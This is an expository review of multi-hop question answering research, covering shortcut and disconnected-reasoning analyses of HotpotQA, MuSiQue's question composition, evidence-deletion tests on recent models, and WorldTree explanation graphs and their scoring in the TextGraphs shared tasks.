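In one HotpotQA example, a model was asked what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. It correctly answered 1999. It gave the same answer to the sub-question that named the film, *End of Days*. But when asked which film has Schwarzenegger in that role, it answered *True Lies*, the subject of a distractor paragraph.

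Tang and colleagues tested three leading systems of the time. Depending on the system, 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions it answered correctly had at least one sub-question that it got wrong. Some of these failures were only differences in wording, such as "City of Angels" without "(film)". With a looser standard for a match, the rates fell to about 38% to 49%.

In the most common failure, as in the Guns N' Roses example, a system got the first sub-question wrong and the second right. A shortcut past the first hop would produce this pattern. In other cases, a system answered the whole question correctly but got the second sub-question wrong, even though the two have the same answer. A shortcut explains this less well. The short sub-questions may have differed too much from the longer questions the models were developed for.

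Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, measured how much the first paragraph helped. On bridge questions, a BERT model had an F1 of 77.86 when it received only the paragraph with the answer, and 79.15 when it received both gold paragraphs in order. Adding a component that compared the two paragraphs raised F1 to 80.77, so the first paragraph did contain information that the standard model had not used. However, this experiment probably understates the value of the first hop, because the first hop often serves mainly to identify the next paragraph, and here the model was already given that paragraph.

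### Disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph experiments show what a deliberately limited model can do. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate how much an ordinary model depends on the same weaknesses. They define disconnected reasoning as finding each supporting fact, or the answer, without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another.

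Their example question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A reader who connects the facts learns that the Cold War started in 1947, then looks for a country that became independent that year and finds India. A model could instead look for any sentence about the Cold War and, separately, any sentence about a country becoming independent. If the text has only one of each, the model returns the right answer and both supporting facts without comparing the dates.

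To test for this, Trivedi and colleagues run the model twice, first on the supplied text $C$ without supporting fact $f_1$, then on $C$ without supporting fact $f_2$. A program combines the two outputs mechanically, keeping the answer the model was more confident about and merging the two selections of supporting facts. If the result is correct, the model can pass without ever receiving both facts together.

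A set of $n$ supporting facts can be divided into two groups in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways, so four facts give seven divisions. The model counts as able to use disconnected reasoning if it succeeds on any of these divisions.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 language model. Its answer F1 on HotpotQA was 71.9, but they attributed only 17.5 of those points to combining facts. That second number was about the same for a much simpler model based on HotpotQA's original baseline, so most of XLNet's advantage over that model was in questions it could answer without combining facts.

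The supporting-fact scores had the same weakness. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the divided texts, and it identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. A model can thus score well at identifying HotpotQA's gold explanations without working out how their sentences fit together.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test can wrongly count connected reasoning as disconnected. A model that has already learned when the Cold War started could connect that date to India's independence even with the first fact missing. Success on the divided texts also shows only that a model can answer without connecting the facts, and it might still connect them when given the full text.

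They also proposed a harder version of HotpotQA in which each question comes with three texts, one containing both supporting facts and two with a fact missing. The model must recognize which text is sufficient, and it gets no credit for its answer if it misjudges any of the three. The answer F1 that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7. On a score that combined answers and supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning fell to 36 with this method, 47 with Jiang and Bansal's altered paragraphs, and 33 with both.

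### How MuSiQue composes its questions

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) introduces a new dataset rather than repairing an old one, and argues that adding hops doesn't by itself make a question harder. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Its chance of answering a question with $k$ hops is at most $p^k$ if it takes every step, but can be as high as $r$ if it skips to the end. With $p = 0.9$ and four hops, taking every step succeeds about 66% of the time. If $r$ is 0.7, skipping works better, and its success rate doesn't fall as the question gets longer. A good dataset needs $r$ to be well below $p^k$.

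Trivedi and colleagues began with single-hop questions from five existing datasets. They joined two questions when the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Before joining a pair, they tested each question on trained models. The second question had the linking name blanked out, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and came with its gold paragraph and nine distractors. The first came with no text at all. With $M$ for the model, $C$ for the text and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the answers, the aim was:

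$$M(q_2 \text{ with } a_1 \text{ removed},\ C) \neq a_2 \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_1,\ \text{no text}) \neq a_1$$

In practice, a second question passed if the overlap between the models' predictions and the correct answer stayed within set thresholds. Only 26.5% passed. For the rest, models could get close enough to the answer without the name that was supposed to link the two hops.

They then joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops. Crowd workers checked that the linking names referred to the same thing and rejected about 8% of them. They also wrote each combination as one natural question. The dataset has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are gold paragraphs from other single-hop questions, which makes them harder to tell apart from the evidence. The training set shares no single-hop questions, answers or gold paragraphs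 with the development and test sets.

The table gives F1 scores on three datasets. The models trained on about 20,000 questions from each.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| One paragraph at a time: answers | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning: answers | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Disconnected reasoning: supporting paragraphs | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |
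| No question given: supporting paragraphs | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

The strangest result is in the last row, where a model that was not given the HotpotQA question could still often identify the gold paragraphs. The source of the distractors probably made this possible. When Trivedi and colleagues tried MuSiQue with distractors from the whole of Wikipedia, a model without the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4.

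The results also weaken the case for 2WikiMultiHopQA as a multi-hop benchmark. Ho and colleagues had found that a single-hop model scored 8.7 points lower on their dataset than on HotpotQA, and took this as a sign that many of its questions needed several hops. Trivedi and colleagues found a difference of 4.7 points, and the supporting paragraphs in 2WikiMultiHopQA were even easier to identify without the question.

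The filter and the separation of training from test data both lowered the single-paragraph model's F1 on MuSiQue, which was 32.0. Without the filter, it would have been 59.2. With an ordinary random split, it would have been 85.1, presumably because the model could memorize answers to the repeated parts.

Some shortcuts remain in MuSiQue. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter on the finished development set with newly trained models, 21% of the second questions failed it. Some of the extra difficulty may also be unrelated to hops, since people scored lower on MuSiQue too. Still, the best model's answer F1 on the development set was 49.8, about 28 points below the human score. A model that worked through the sub-questions in order scored 57.9 on two-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop ones.

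### Searching all of Wikipedia

Using HotpotQA's full-wiki setting is another way to make the questions require more than one hop. Wikipedia has articles on many animals with former names, so a model can no longer answer the bonobo question by finding the only animal. Min and colleagues recommended this kind of test, and their single-paragraph model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 38.40.

Most of that loss may come from retrieval rather than reasoning, though. The search program looked for paragraphs that shared words with the question, so it often missed the one with the answer. The bonobo question, for example, does not contain the word "bonobo". When Min and colleagues gave the model 500 retrieved paragraphs, its F1 was 39.12. Adding the two gold paragraphs raised it to 53.12, more than half of the maximum, even though the model could not combine paragraphs and had hundreds of distractors.

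The table of bridge questions also shows a limit to how much the full-wiki setting can help. In that setting, the 35 questions with weak distractors may need both hops, as 27 others already did. The other 34 valid questions remain single-hop in any collection of text. For example, someone looking for the founder of Kaiser Ventures can search for the company by name.

*Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) points out that searching a larger collection makes HotpotQA's comparison questions only slightly harder, because they usually name both things to look up. In Yang and colleagues' results, the baseline's F1 on comparison questions fell from 55.05 to 50.70 in the full-wiki setting, while its F1 on bridge questions fell from 59.09 to 30.42.

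The full-wiki setting does restore a hop in the search. To find the bonobo article, a system can look up the reserve, read which animal it protects and then search for that animal. This hop remains a source of errors in newer systems. In *PRISM* (2025), which uses language models to retrieve evidence, 90.4% of the HotpotQA questions for which the system retrieved incomplete evidence were bridge questions, only moderately above their share of the development set, about 79%. Around 37% of the answers that did not match the gold answer came after the system had found all the evidence, so better retrieval alone would not have corrected them.

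### Deleting evidence from 2026 models

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Tao and colleagues repeated the basic test in 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They gave each model the full text, then deleted the evidence for one hop at a time and asked the question again. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of background text.

Their main measure is the behavioral necessity rate. For each question that a model answers correctly with the full text, they calculate the share of hops whose deletion makes the answer wrong, and then average over the questions:

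$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{deletions that make answer } i \text{ wrong}}{\text{hops tested in question } i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions answered correctly with the full text. If every hop were necessary, the rate would be 100%. The results below are averages over the three models.

| Dataset | Correct, full text | Correct, one hop deleted | Correct, background deleted | Necessity rate |
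|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (300 questions) | 81.2% | 69.7% | 81.5% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (300) | 88.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue (790) | 87.4% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 27.4% |

Deleting background text made almost no difference, so the fall in accuracy came from losing the evidence. But the rates are too low for the shortcuts of 2019 alone to explain. If a model skipped the first hop of a two-hop question and read the answer from the second paragraph, deleting the second hop's evidence would still stop it, which would give a rate of 50%. A rate of 16.6% means the models must often have answered without either piece of evidence. They may have found the answer in the remaining text, guessed between two options, or recalled it from their training data.

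MuSiQue's filters did not prevent this either. Trivedi and colleagues had designed them against much smaller models and tested only the first question in each pair without any text.

The necessity rate was higher, at 48.9%, when Tao and colleagues tested a version of HotpotQA with more competitive distractors, which form complete but incorrect chains. The comparison is approximate because the questions differed from those in their ordinary HotpotQA sample.

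They then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions, replacing the people, works and places with invented ones so that a model could not recall the answers, and adding a competing chain for each hop. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at the Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. Because the text names two museums, someone looking for the one with the son's manuscript can't just pick the only museum mentioned.

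The models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, and the average necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Around two thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched the endpoint of a competing chain, such as the West Museum in the illustration.

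## How WorldTree builds an explanation graph

WorldTree's annotators started with exam questions that came with no accompanying text, and had to find or write the facts that explain each answer. HotpotQA's workers instead wrote questions to fit the paragraphs they were given.

### From exam question to reviewed graph

One question asks what water molecules do as water starts to freeze, and the answer is that they "decrease in speed." The annotator first had to identify the principle behind the question and the reasoning that leads to the answer. According to Xie and colleagues, this question tests changes in states of matter.

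Annotators next looked for facts, using a web tool that Jansen and colleagues built for the 2018 version of WorldTree. The tool searched a store of facts by keyword and returned both single facts and whole explanations of earlier questions, so that annotators could reuse parts of them. It also drew the unfinished explanation as a graph, with coloured lines between sentences that shared words. This helped annotators notice gaps, such as an important term that no fact covered yet.

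An explanation graph is a set of facts, each of which must share a word with the question, the answer or another fact in the set. The annotator also labeled each fact by its role. Central facts state the principle that the question tests. Grounding facts connect the principle to the particular case, such as water. Lexical glue facts connect different wordings of the same idea. Xie and colleagues print five facts for the freezing question, and the last column lists some of the words that link them.

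| | Role | Fact | Linking words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central | Freezing means that matter changes from a liquid into a solid by decreasing heat energy | "freezing" (question), "heat energy" (fact 4) |
| 2 | Central | When the temperature of a substance decreases, its molecules move slower | "molecules" (question), "temperature" (fact 4) |
| 3 | Grounding | Water is a kind of substance | "water" (question), "substance" (fact 2) |
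| 4 | Grounding | Temperature is a measure of heat energy | "heat energy" (fact 1), "temperature" (fact 2) |
| 5 | Lexical glue | To slow down means to decrease speed | "slow" (fact 2), "decrease speed" (answer) |

The facts form an argument in the order 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. Freezing takes heat energy out of the water. Temperature is a measure of heat energy, so the temperature falls. Water is a substance, and the molecules of a substance slow down as its temperature falls. Slowing down is the same as decreasing in speed. The argument is a school-level simplification, since pure water stays at about 0°C while it freezes.

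The graph does not record that order. Jansen and Ustalov (2020), in *TextGraphs 2020 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*, describe the facts as having no narrative order. For each question, the corpus stores a list of facts with their roles, and a program can work out the links by comparing words. Some of those links are irrelevant to the reasoning. For example, fact 1 and the answer share the word "decrease", but fact 1 is about a decrease in heat energy and the answer is about a decrease in speed.

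Each explanation then went through four rounds of review. The annotator checked it twice and marked it as ready. A second annotator looked for missing steps and for inconsistencies with existing explanations, then listed suggested changes, which the first annotator made. Reviewing took about a third of the total time.

Jansen and colleagues relied on this review, and on showing annotators similar past explanations, because they found agreement between annotators hard to measure. A question can have many correct explanations, and annotators may word the same fact differently or go into different amounts of detail. Both methods make the corpus more consistent, but they also mean that the annotators did not work independently. Similar WorldTree explanations are therefore weak evidence that two people would have explained the answers alike on their own.

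### Role labels

The boundaries between roles are blurry. "Temperature is a measure of heat energy" is a grounding fact in the freezing explanation. In an example from the 2018 paper, about what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, the same sentence is lexical glue. Annotators label a fact separately in each explanation, so its role can change, but in both of these it seems to connect "temperature" with "heat energy".

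The 2018 version had a fourth label, background, for extra information that the inference doesn't strictly require. In the kinetic energy example, the background fact is that matter is made of molecules. Xie and colleagues reduced the labels to three for the 2020 version. They report an average of 5.6 facts per explanation, of which 2.4 are central, 1.6 are grounding and 1.3 are lexical glue. The three averages add up to only 5.3, so some facts may have kept the old label. One of the 2020 explanations that Jansen and Ustalov print still contains a background fact.

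### Facts as table rows

WorldTree's store of facts, which the project calls a tablestore, is a set of tables. Each table covers one kind of relation, such as what something is a kind of, what it is part of, what it requires or how it changes. Each fact is one row. The freezing fact comes from a table of changes, which includes these rows:

| Process name | Who or what | From | Into | By, through or how |
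|---|---|---|---|---|
| freezing | matter; a substance | liquid | solid | decreasing heat energy |
| melting | matter; a substance | solid | liquid | increasing heat energy |
| condensing | matter; a substance | gas | liquid | decreasing heat energy |

The columns make the row a structured relation, so a program can look up what freezing turns a liquid into without interpreting a sentence. It can also check whether the end state of one change matches the starting state of another. Where a cell contains alternatives separated by a semicolon, any of them can be used.

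The full table also has what Jansen and colleagues call filler columns, which hold the words in between, such as "means" and "into a". With the filler included, a program can read the row from left to right as an ordinary English sentence. Another table lists the roles in a process. Its row on animals in food chains has six content cells: food chain, animal, consumer, eats, producers or other animals, and food. The filler words join these into a sentence about an animal's role as a consumer.

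Researchers can therefore test a system that reasons over relations and a system that reads text on the same knowledge. The tables have two to 16 content columns, compared with two to five in the Aristo Tablestore, an earlier set of science tables. Jansen and colleagues preferred many narrow columns because they made new rows easier to write and kept the parts of a relation separate.

An explanation refers to its rows by identification number, so the annotators could reword a fact or reorganize a table without rewriting the explanations that used it. Many explanations could also share one fact, which later made it possible to look for recurring patterns.

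### Size, cost and missing questions

| | 2018 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions reported | 1,680 | 5,114 |
| US school grades | 3 to 5 | 3 to 9 |
| Tables | 62 | 66 |
| Facts in the store | 4,950 | 9,216 |
| Facts used in at least one explanation | 3,686 | 7,737 |
| Average facts per explanation | 6.3 | 5.6 |

In 2018, annotators took five to ten minutes to write most explanations, and the review took about five more. At 15 minutes each, the roughly 3,400 explanations that Xie and colleagues added would take 850 hours, close to their figure of about 1,000 hours of additional annotation.

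Later papers use fewer questions. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) divide 4,376 questions into 2,210 for training, 496 for development and 1,670 for testing.

The reason for the difference appears in *Link for test data?* (jeshuren, 2020), a forum thread for a competition that used the corpus. Peter Jansen, who led the WorldTree project, wrote there that about 14% of the explanations were essentially duplicates. Different annotators had explained the same question, and the team had merged their explanations for version 2.1. Taking 14% off 5,114 leaves about 4,400, so the larger number is better understood as a count of explanations. The project's download page, Explanation Bank, still offers the unmerged set for studying how far annotators agree.

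Neither version covers everything in the exams. Jansen and colleagues started in 2018 with 2,201 questions, none of which required a diagram. They left out about 20% (the drop from 2,201 to 1,680 is closer to 24%) because the explanations needed specialized knowledge, such as spatial or mathematical, that did not fit the format. For their 2016 explanations, they had removed about 18% of the questions for much the same reason. WorldTree is therefore a sample of the science questions whose answers people can explain in short sentences. A system that does well on it might still fail to explain an answer that depends on a calculation or on the positions of the Sun and Moon.

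### How much detail to include

The format doesn't specify how much the reader already knows. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which characteristic would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire. The correct answer is thick bark. They distinguish four levels of detail, each adding facts to the previous level.

| Level | Facts added |
|---|---|
| Expert, such as a teacher | Bark is a protective covering around a tree's trunk and branches |
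| Novice, such as a fourth-grade student | The thicker an object is, the better it resists damage |
| Young child, about five years old | Protecting something means preventing harm; fire harms living things; thickness is a measure of how thick something is; a tree is a living thing |
| First principles | Protecting a living thing is good for its survival and health |

WorldTree aims for a level of detail between the last two, in the expectation that systems would need detailed training data because a computer has none of the everyday experience that lets a teacher stop after one sentence. Explaining everything from first principles would have taken too much work, since so much of what people know about the world is unstated.

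The list has no natural end, because a reader could still ask why thicker objects resist damage better, or why preventing harm helps a living thing survive. Xie and colleagues kept the informal aim of making explanations meaningful to a five-year-old, but they did not test whether the explanations achieved this and do not claim that they do.

The finished explanation for the thick-bark question, which Jansen and Ustalov reproduce, has 13 facts: seven central, two grounding, three lexical glue and one background. Several concern the question's wording. One equates a part of something with a characteristic of it, apparently because the question uses the word "characteristic" and bark is a part of a tree. Another states that helping something has a positive impact on it. None mentions heat, although the question is about surviving heat and thick bark protects a tree largely by insulating the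 living tissue underneath. The extra detail is mostly about word meanings and categories, and much less about how bark works.

Everyday facts sometimes matter most in an explanation. Another question asks what petrified palm trees near glaciers show about an area, and the answer is that its climate was once tropical. The gold explanation includes the general principle that a plant used to live where people find its fossils. But reaching the answer also requires the fact that palm trees usually live in tropical areas, which Xie and colleagues class as world knowledge rather than core science.

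The level of explanation also affects how difficult the questions appear. The 2016 explanations averaged four sentences, and Jansen and colleagues thought many of them would seem too wordy to a human reader. The 2018 explanations, for exams at the same school level, averaged 6.3 facts. The WorldTree papers describe science questions as requiring about six facts to answer and explain, but this number depends partly on the instructions to annotators. In the freezing example, a teacher might need only the fact about temperature and molecular speed. The number of facts can't be compared directly with HotpotQA's two paragraphs or treated as a number of hops.

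### Shared words and lexical glue

The second choice that shaped the explanations was to link facts by shared words. Related facts may have no important words in common. Jansen and Ustalov give the example of one fact about freezing, which mentions decreasing heat energy, and another about using a fridge to cool things. Most adults would easily see the connection, but a WorldTree explanation that used both would need a third fact to link them, namely that cooling means decreasing heat energy.

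Jansen and Ustalov call lexical glue an artifact of this requirement and think an explanation for adults would probably not need it. Lexical glue makes up 1.3 of the 5.6 facts in an average explanation, or nearly a quarter. If a model returned only the first four facts for the freezing question, a reader would lose very little, but the model's recall would fall to 0.80.

The argument for including lexical glue is that it makes each step visible. A system that matches words can get from "move slower" to "decrease in speed" only if a fact connects them. Jansen and colleagues called such links bridge sentences in their 2016 corpus and added them specifically to support automated inference. Lexical glue is therefore useful for systems that match words, but it counts toward the gold explanation even when the system being tested works differently.

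### Semantic drift

Following shared words from fact to fact can also lead a system away from the question. This problem, called semantic drift, tends to grow as the chain gets longer, because each link depends on a signal, such as a shared word, that can mislead. For example, a system that starts from a question about varieties of apples in an orchard might reach a fact about Apple computers. In *Higher-order Lexical Semantic Models for Non-factoid Answer Reranking*, Fried, Jansen and colleagues (2015) found that drift accumulates as a system moves through a graph, and that controlling it was important for good results.

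Drift can occur even when a word has only one meaning. In WorldTree's table of changes, the rows for freezing and melting both contain "liquid", "solid" and "heat energy". A system that starts from freezing and follows "heat energy" can easily arrive at melting, where heat energy increases. If it continues from there, it will wrongly infer that water molecules speed up during freezing.

*Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs* (Jansen, 2018) measured how often shared words lead to useful combinations of sentences. Using 14 elementary science questions and three collections of sentences, Jansen rated how likely each sentence was to contribute to an explanation of the correct answer. One question was about the main purpose of a peach tree's flowers, and the correct answer was to attract bees for pollination. A sentence about how flowers help a plant to reproduce got the highest rating.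 A sentence about the lifespan of a worker bee was off topic, although it shares a word with the answer.

A program then looked for pairs of sentences that could connect a question to its answer. One sentence had to share a word with the question, the other with the answer, and the two had to have a further word in common. The table shows how often both sentences had the highest rating.

| Collection | Sentences | Pairs with both sentences highly useful |
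|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the 2016 explanations | 1,364 | 13.4% |
| Two school study guides | 2,503 | 3.0% |
| Simple Wikipedia | 848,920 | 0.04% |

In the study guides, both sentences were off topic in 42.2% of the pairs. Requiring the two sentences to share at least two more words raised the proportion of highly useful pairs from 3.0% to 12.5%. Jansen estimated that a random chain of four sentences linked by single words would be useful about once in 187,000 attempts in the study guides, and once in 17 million in Simple Wikipedia.

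Those last two numbers are extrapolated from a small set of questions, and for Simple Wikipedia Jansen rated only a sample of sentences for seven of them. Both numbers also assume that the next sentence is chosen at random. A system that considers context should do much better, and many later systems for WorldTree use language models to judge which facts are relevant instead of relying on shared words alone. Jansen also suspected that other common ways of linking sentences, such as lists of synonyms, would find more of the relevant sentences but let in even more irrelevant ones.

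WorldTree most resembles the first collection, because its annotators wrote the facts to fit together. Even there, only about one in seven linked pairs consisted of two highly useful sentences. The word-overlap rule ensures that the gold facts are connected to each other, but they are also connected to many facts that do not belong in the explanation.

### Which kinds of knowledge appear

Because every fact belongs to a table, it is easy to count how many explanations use each kind of knowledge. These are some of the most common kinds.

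| Kind of knowledge | 2018 | 2020 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | 78% | 73% | Water is a kind of substance |
| Synonymy | 61% | 57% | Damage means harm |
| Actions | 25% | 26% | A source of something produces it |
| If/then | 21% | 19% | If heat is added to a substance, the substance absorbs it |
| Cause | 17% | 17% | Fire causes harm to trees |
| Changes from one state to another | 14% | 14% | Melting turns a solid into a liquid |
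| Coupled relationships | 7% | 8% | As an object's thickness increases, so does its resistance to damage |

The percentages overlap because most explanations use several kinds of knowledge. Taxonomic and synonymy facts rank highest partly because the choices about detail and shared words bring in facts a teacher would not need to hear, such as that a tree is a living thing or that damage means harm.

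The 17% figure counts only explanations with a fact from the table called Cause. It misses some explanations that involve causes, because a fact's table depends partly on how the annotator worded it. The freezing explanation is about what a loss of heat does to molecules, but none of its five facts uses the word "cause". In 2016, Jansen and colleagues let a sentence belong to several types at once. They classed "cooling means decreasing heat", for example, as both a definition and a change. On that basis, 45% of 212 explanations involved a change and 21% involved a cause. The questions were not the same, but the much higher figure for changes suggests that counting by table misses a good deal.

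Xie and colleagues label eight of the tables they list "complex inference", including those for causes, changes, coupled relationships and if/then rules. The shares of explanations that use each of these tables add up to 75%, so at least a quarter of the explanations contain no fact from any of them. The 2016 corpus has an explanation of this kind for a question about which of four organisms has cells with cell walls. The answer is a pine tree, and the whole explanation is that a pine tree is a kind of plant and that a cell wall is part of a plant cell.

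## Scoring an explanation against a gold explanation

A WorldTree explanation can draw on any of more than 9,000 facts, and few early systems could combine more than two or three. *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Jansen and Ustalov, 2019) therefore proposed a simpler task, explanation regeneration, as a stepping stone. A system receives a question and its correct answer, and ranks every fact in the store from most to least likely to be in the gold explanation. It does not have to answer the question, decide how many facts to include or show how the facts fit together.

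### Average precision

A good ranking puts the gold facts near the top. To measure this, a program goes down the list and calculates the precision each time it reaches a gold fact, then averages those values. If the gold explanation has $n$ facts, at ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_n$, the average precision is:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

Xie and colleagues give the example of a question about a meteor that compresses the air in front of it as it passes through the atmosphere. The correct answer is that the meteor increases in temperature, and the gold explanation has five facts. A baseline system, which compares words and gives more weight to rare ones, ranked them 1st, 7th, 137th, 215th and 8,650th:

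$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{7} + \frac{3}{137} + \frac{4}{215} + \frac{5}{8650}\right) \approx 0.27$$

About three quarters of this score comes from the first fact, that the air in front of a meteor compresses when the meteor enters the atmosphere. That fact mostly repeats the question. The top ten facts include "shooting star is synonymous with meteor" but not the principle behind the answer, that a gas gets hotter when it compresses.

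Average precision depends very little on the exact ranks of gold facts far down the list. If the last gold fact had come 216th, the score would still round to 0.27, but if the second had come 2nd instead of 7th, it would have been 0.41.

### The TextGraphs competitions

Jansen and Ustalov ran the task as a competition at TextGraphs, a workshop series on graph-based methods for language processing. The main measure was mean average precision (MAP), the mean of the average precision scores for all test questions.

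| Year | Material to rank | Measure | Baseline | Winner | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WorldTree facts, 2018 version | MAP | 0.296 | ChainsOfReasoning | 0.563 |
| 2020 | WorldTree facts, 2020 version | MAP | 0.234 | Baidu PGL | 0.603 |
| 2021 | WorldTree facts, 2020 version | NDCG | 0.501 | DeepBlueAI | 0.820 |
| 2022 | Premises for mathematical proofs | MAP | 0.123 | IJS | 0.154 |

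The 2020 competition was harder, as the lower baseline shows, because it added middle-school questions and nearly doubled the number of facts. The 2021 score isn't comparable with the earlier ones because *TextGraphs 2021 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues, 2021) replaced the gold explanations with graded relevance ratings, and MAP with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG adds up the ratings of the ranked facts, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. *TextGraphs 2022 Shared Task on Natural Language Premise Selection* (Valentino, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) dropped WorldTree and had systems find the statements most useful for proving a theorem.

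All three winners on WorldTree relied on language models. In 2020, according to Jansen and Ustalov, Baidu's first model reached a MAP of 0.48 on its own. Using a second model to reorder its shortlist raised this to 0.59, and adding a network designed to combine information from several facts raised it by only about 0.01 more.

These results are therefore rather weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning. One question in the 2019 data is why recycling newspapers is good for the environment, and the answer is that it helps conserve resources. Any system that compares words can find the gold fact about recycling and conserving resources. But "trees are a source of paper" shares no words with the question or answer, so a system has to reach it some other way, perhaps through the fact that a newspaper is made of paper. Baidu's system had a MAP of 0.69 on gold facts that shared at least two content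 words with the question or answer, but only 0.29 on those that shared none, slightly below the runner-up's 0.31. Jansen and Ustalov point out that this comparison is only a rough test of multi-hop reasoning, because a system may also use the links between facts that do resemble the question.

MAP also weights every gold fact equally, whatever its role. Baidu's system was better than the runner-up at finding central facts (0.65 against 0.57) and worse at finding lexical glue (0.30 against 0.39). Their overall scores were close, at 0.603 and 0.584, but a student would probably prefer Baidu's ranking by a wider margin.

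A more serious problem is that a relevant fact outside the gold explanation counts as an error. For example, one question asks how being green helps a grass snake, and the answer is that it helps the snake hide when threatened. The gold explanation includes a fact about prey using camouflage to hide from predators, but a system gets no credit for "camouflage is a kind of adaptation for hiding in an environment". In 2019, Jansen and Ustalov checked the top 20 facts from each system by hand for 14 questions. Depending on the system and the length of the list, 12% to 27% of the facts were highly relevant but not gold.

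Counting those facts could change how the systems rank. Of the winner's top ten facts, 34% were gold and another 17% were highly relevant. For a system from the company Red Dragon AI, the figures were 29% and 26%, which put it slightly ahead in total. The comparison covered only 14 questions, so the difference could easily be chance, but it raised the possibility that the gold explanations favored some systems over others.

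### Ratings from science teachers

In 2021, Jansen and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million ratings, so they made a shortlist for each question. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the gold explanations, took each model's 20 highest-ranked facts, and added any gold facts that both had missed. The shortlists averaged 29 facts, or about 126,000 in total.

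Three graduate students in education, who had each taught science for 8 to 20 years, rated the facts. Each fact received independent ratings from two of them. The examples below are for a question that asks what sulfur pollution from fossil fuels contributes to, and whose answer is "acid rain".

| Rating | Meaning | Example | In the gold explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Core | Emitting sulfur dioxide causes acid rain | Yes |
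| 2 | Important | Burning fossil fuels causes pollution | No |
| 1 | Extra detail | Coal is a kind of fossil fuel | No |
| 0 | Irrelevant | The air contains carbon dioxide | No |

The teachers found the task difficult even after a lot of training. They gave the same rating 61% of the time, and 88% of their disagreements were by a single step. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. The teachers told Jansen and colleagues that they mostly differed over the boundaries between ratings, since some preferred fuller explanations and others preferred minimal ones.

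The teachers considered 98.5% of the gold facts relevant, so the gold explanations contain few real mistakes. But the teachers also found about 80,600 relevant facts that were not gold, and rated about 43,600 of these as important or core. That is around 18 additional relevant facts per question, while a typical gold explanation has six facts.

The total of 80,600 is somewhat generous because Jansen and colleagues averaged the two ratings and rounded up, so a fact counts as relevant even if one teacher called it irrelevant and the other called it extra detail. The 7,245 non-gold facts with a final rating of "core", more than one per question, are stronger evidence. Under the rounding rule, both teachers must have rated each of these facts at least important, and at least one must have rated it core.

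Jansen and colleagues then scored three models against both the gold explanations and the teachers' ratings. TFR-BERT, the third model, reorders the 100 facts that BERT ranks highest.

| Model | MAP, gold facts | MAP, rated extra detail or higher | MAP, rated important or higher | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

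TFR-BERT came last when scored against the gold facts, but first when important and core facts counted. When extra details counted too, RoBERTa led again. The top model therefore depended on how much detail was counted as part of an explanation.

Jansen and colleagues conclude that a single gold explanation may not support meaningful comparisons between models. But this table is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because TFR-BERT was trained on the teachers' ratings and the other two models on the gold explanations. Unsurprisingly, TFR-BERT did better when the teachers' ratings were the standard.

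### Relevant facts that don't form an explanation

The 2021 competition used the teachers' ratings for scoring. One competitor, mdda (2021), objected in *Evaluation Criteria*, a thread on the competition's forum, that this turned the task into guessing what the teachers thought of each fact separately. mdda argued that a system had little reason to find facts that formed a coherent explanation, and that ranking facts by the ratings would score higher than reproducing the gold explanation.

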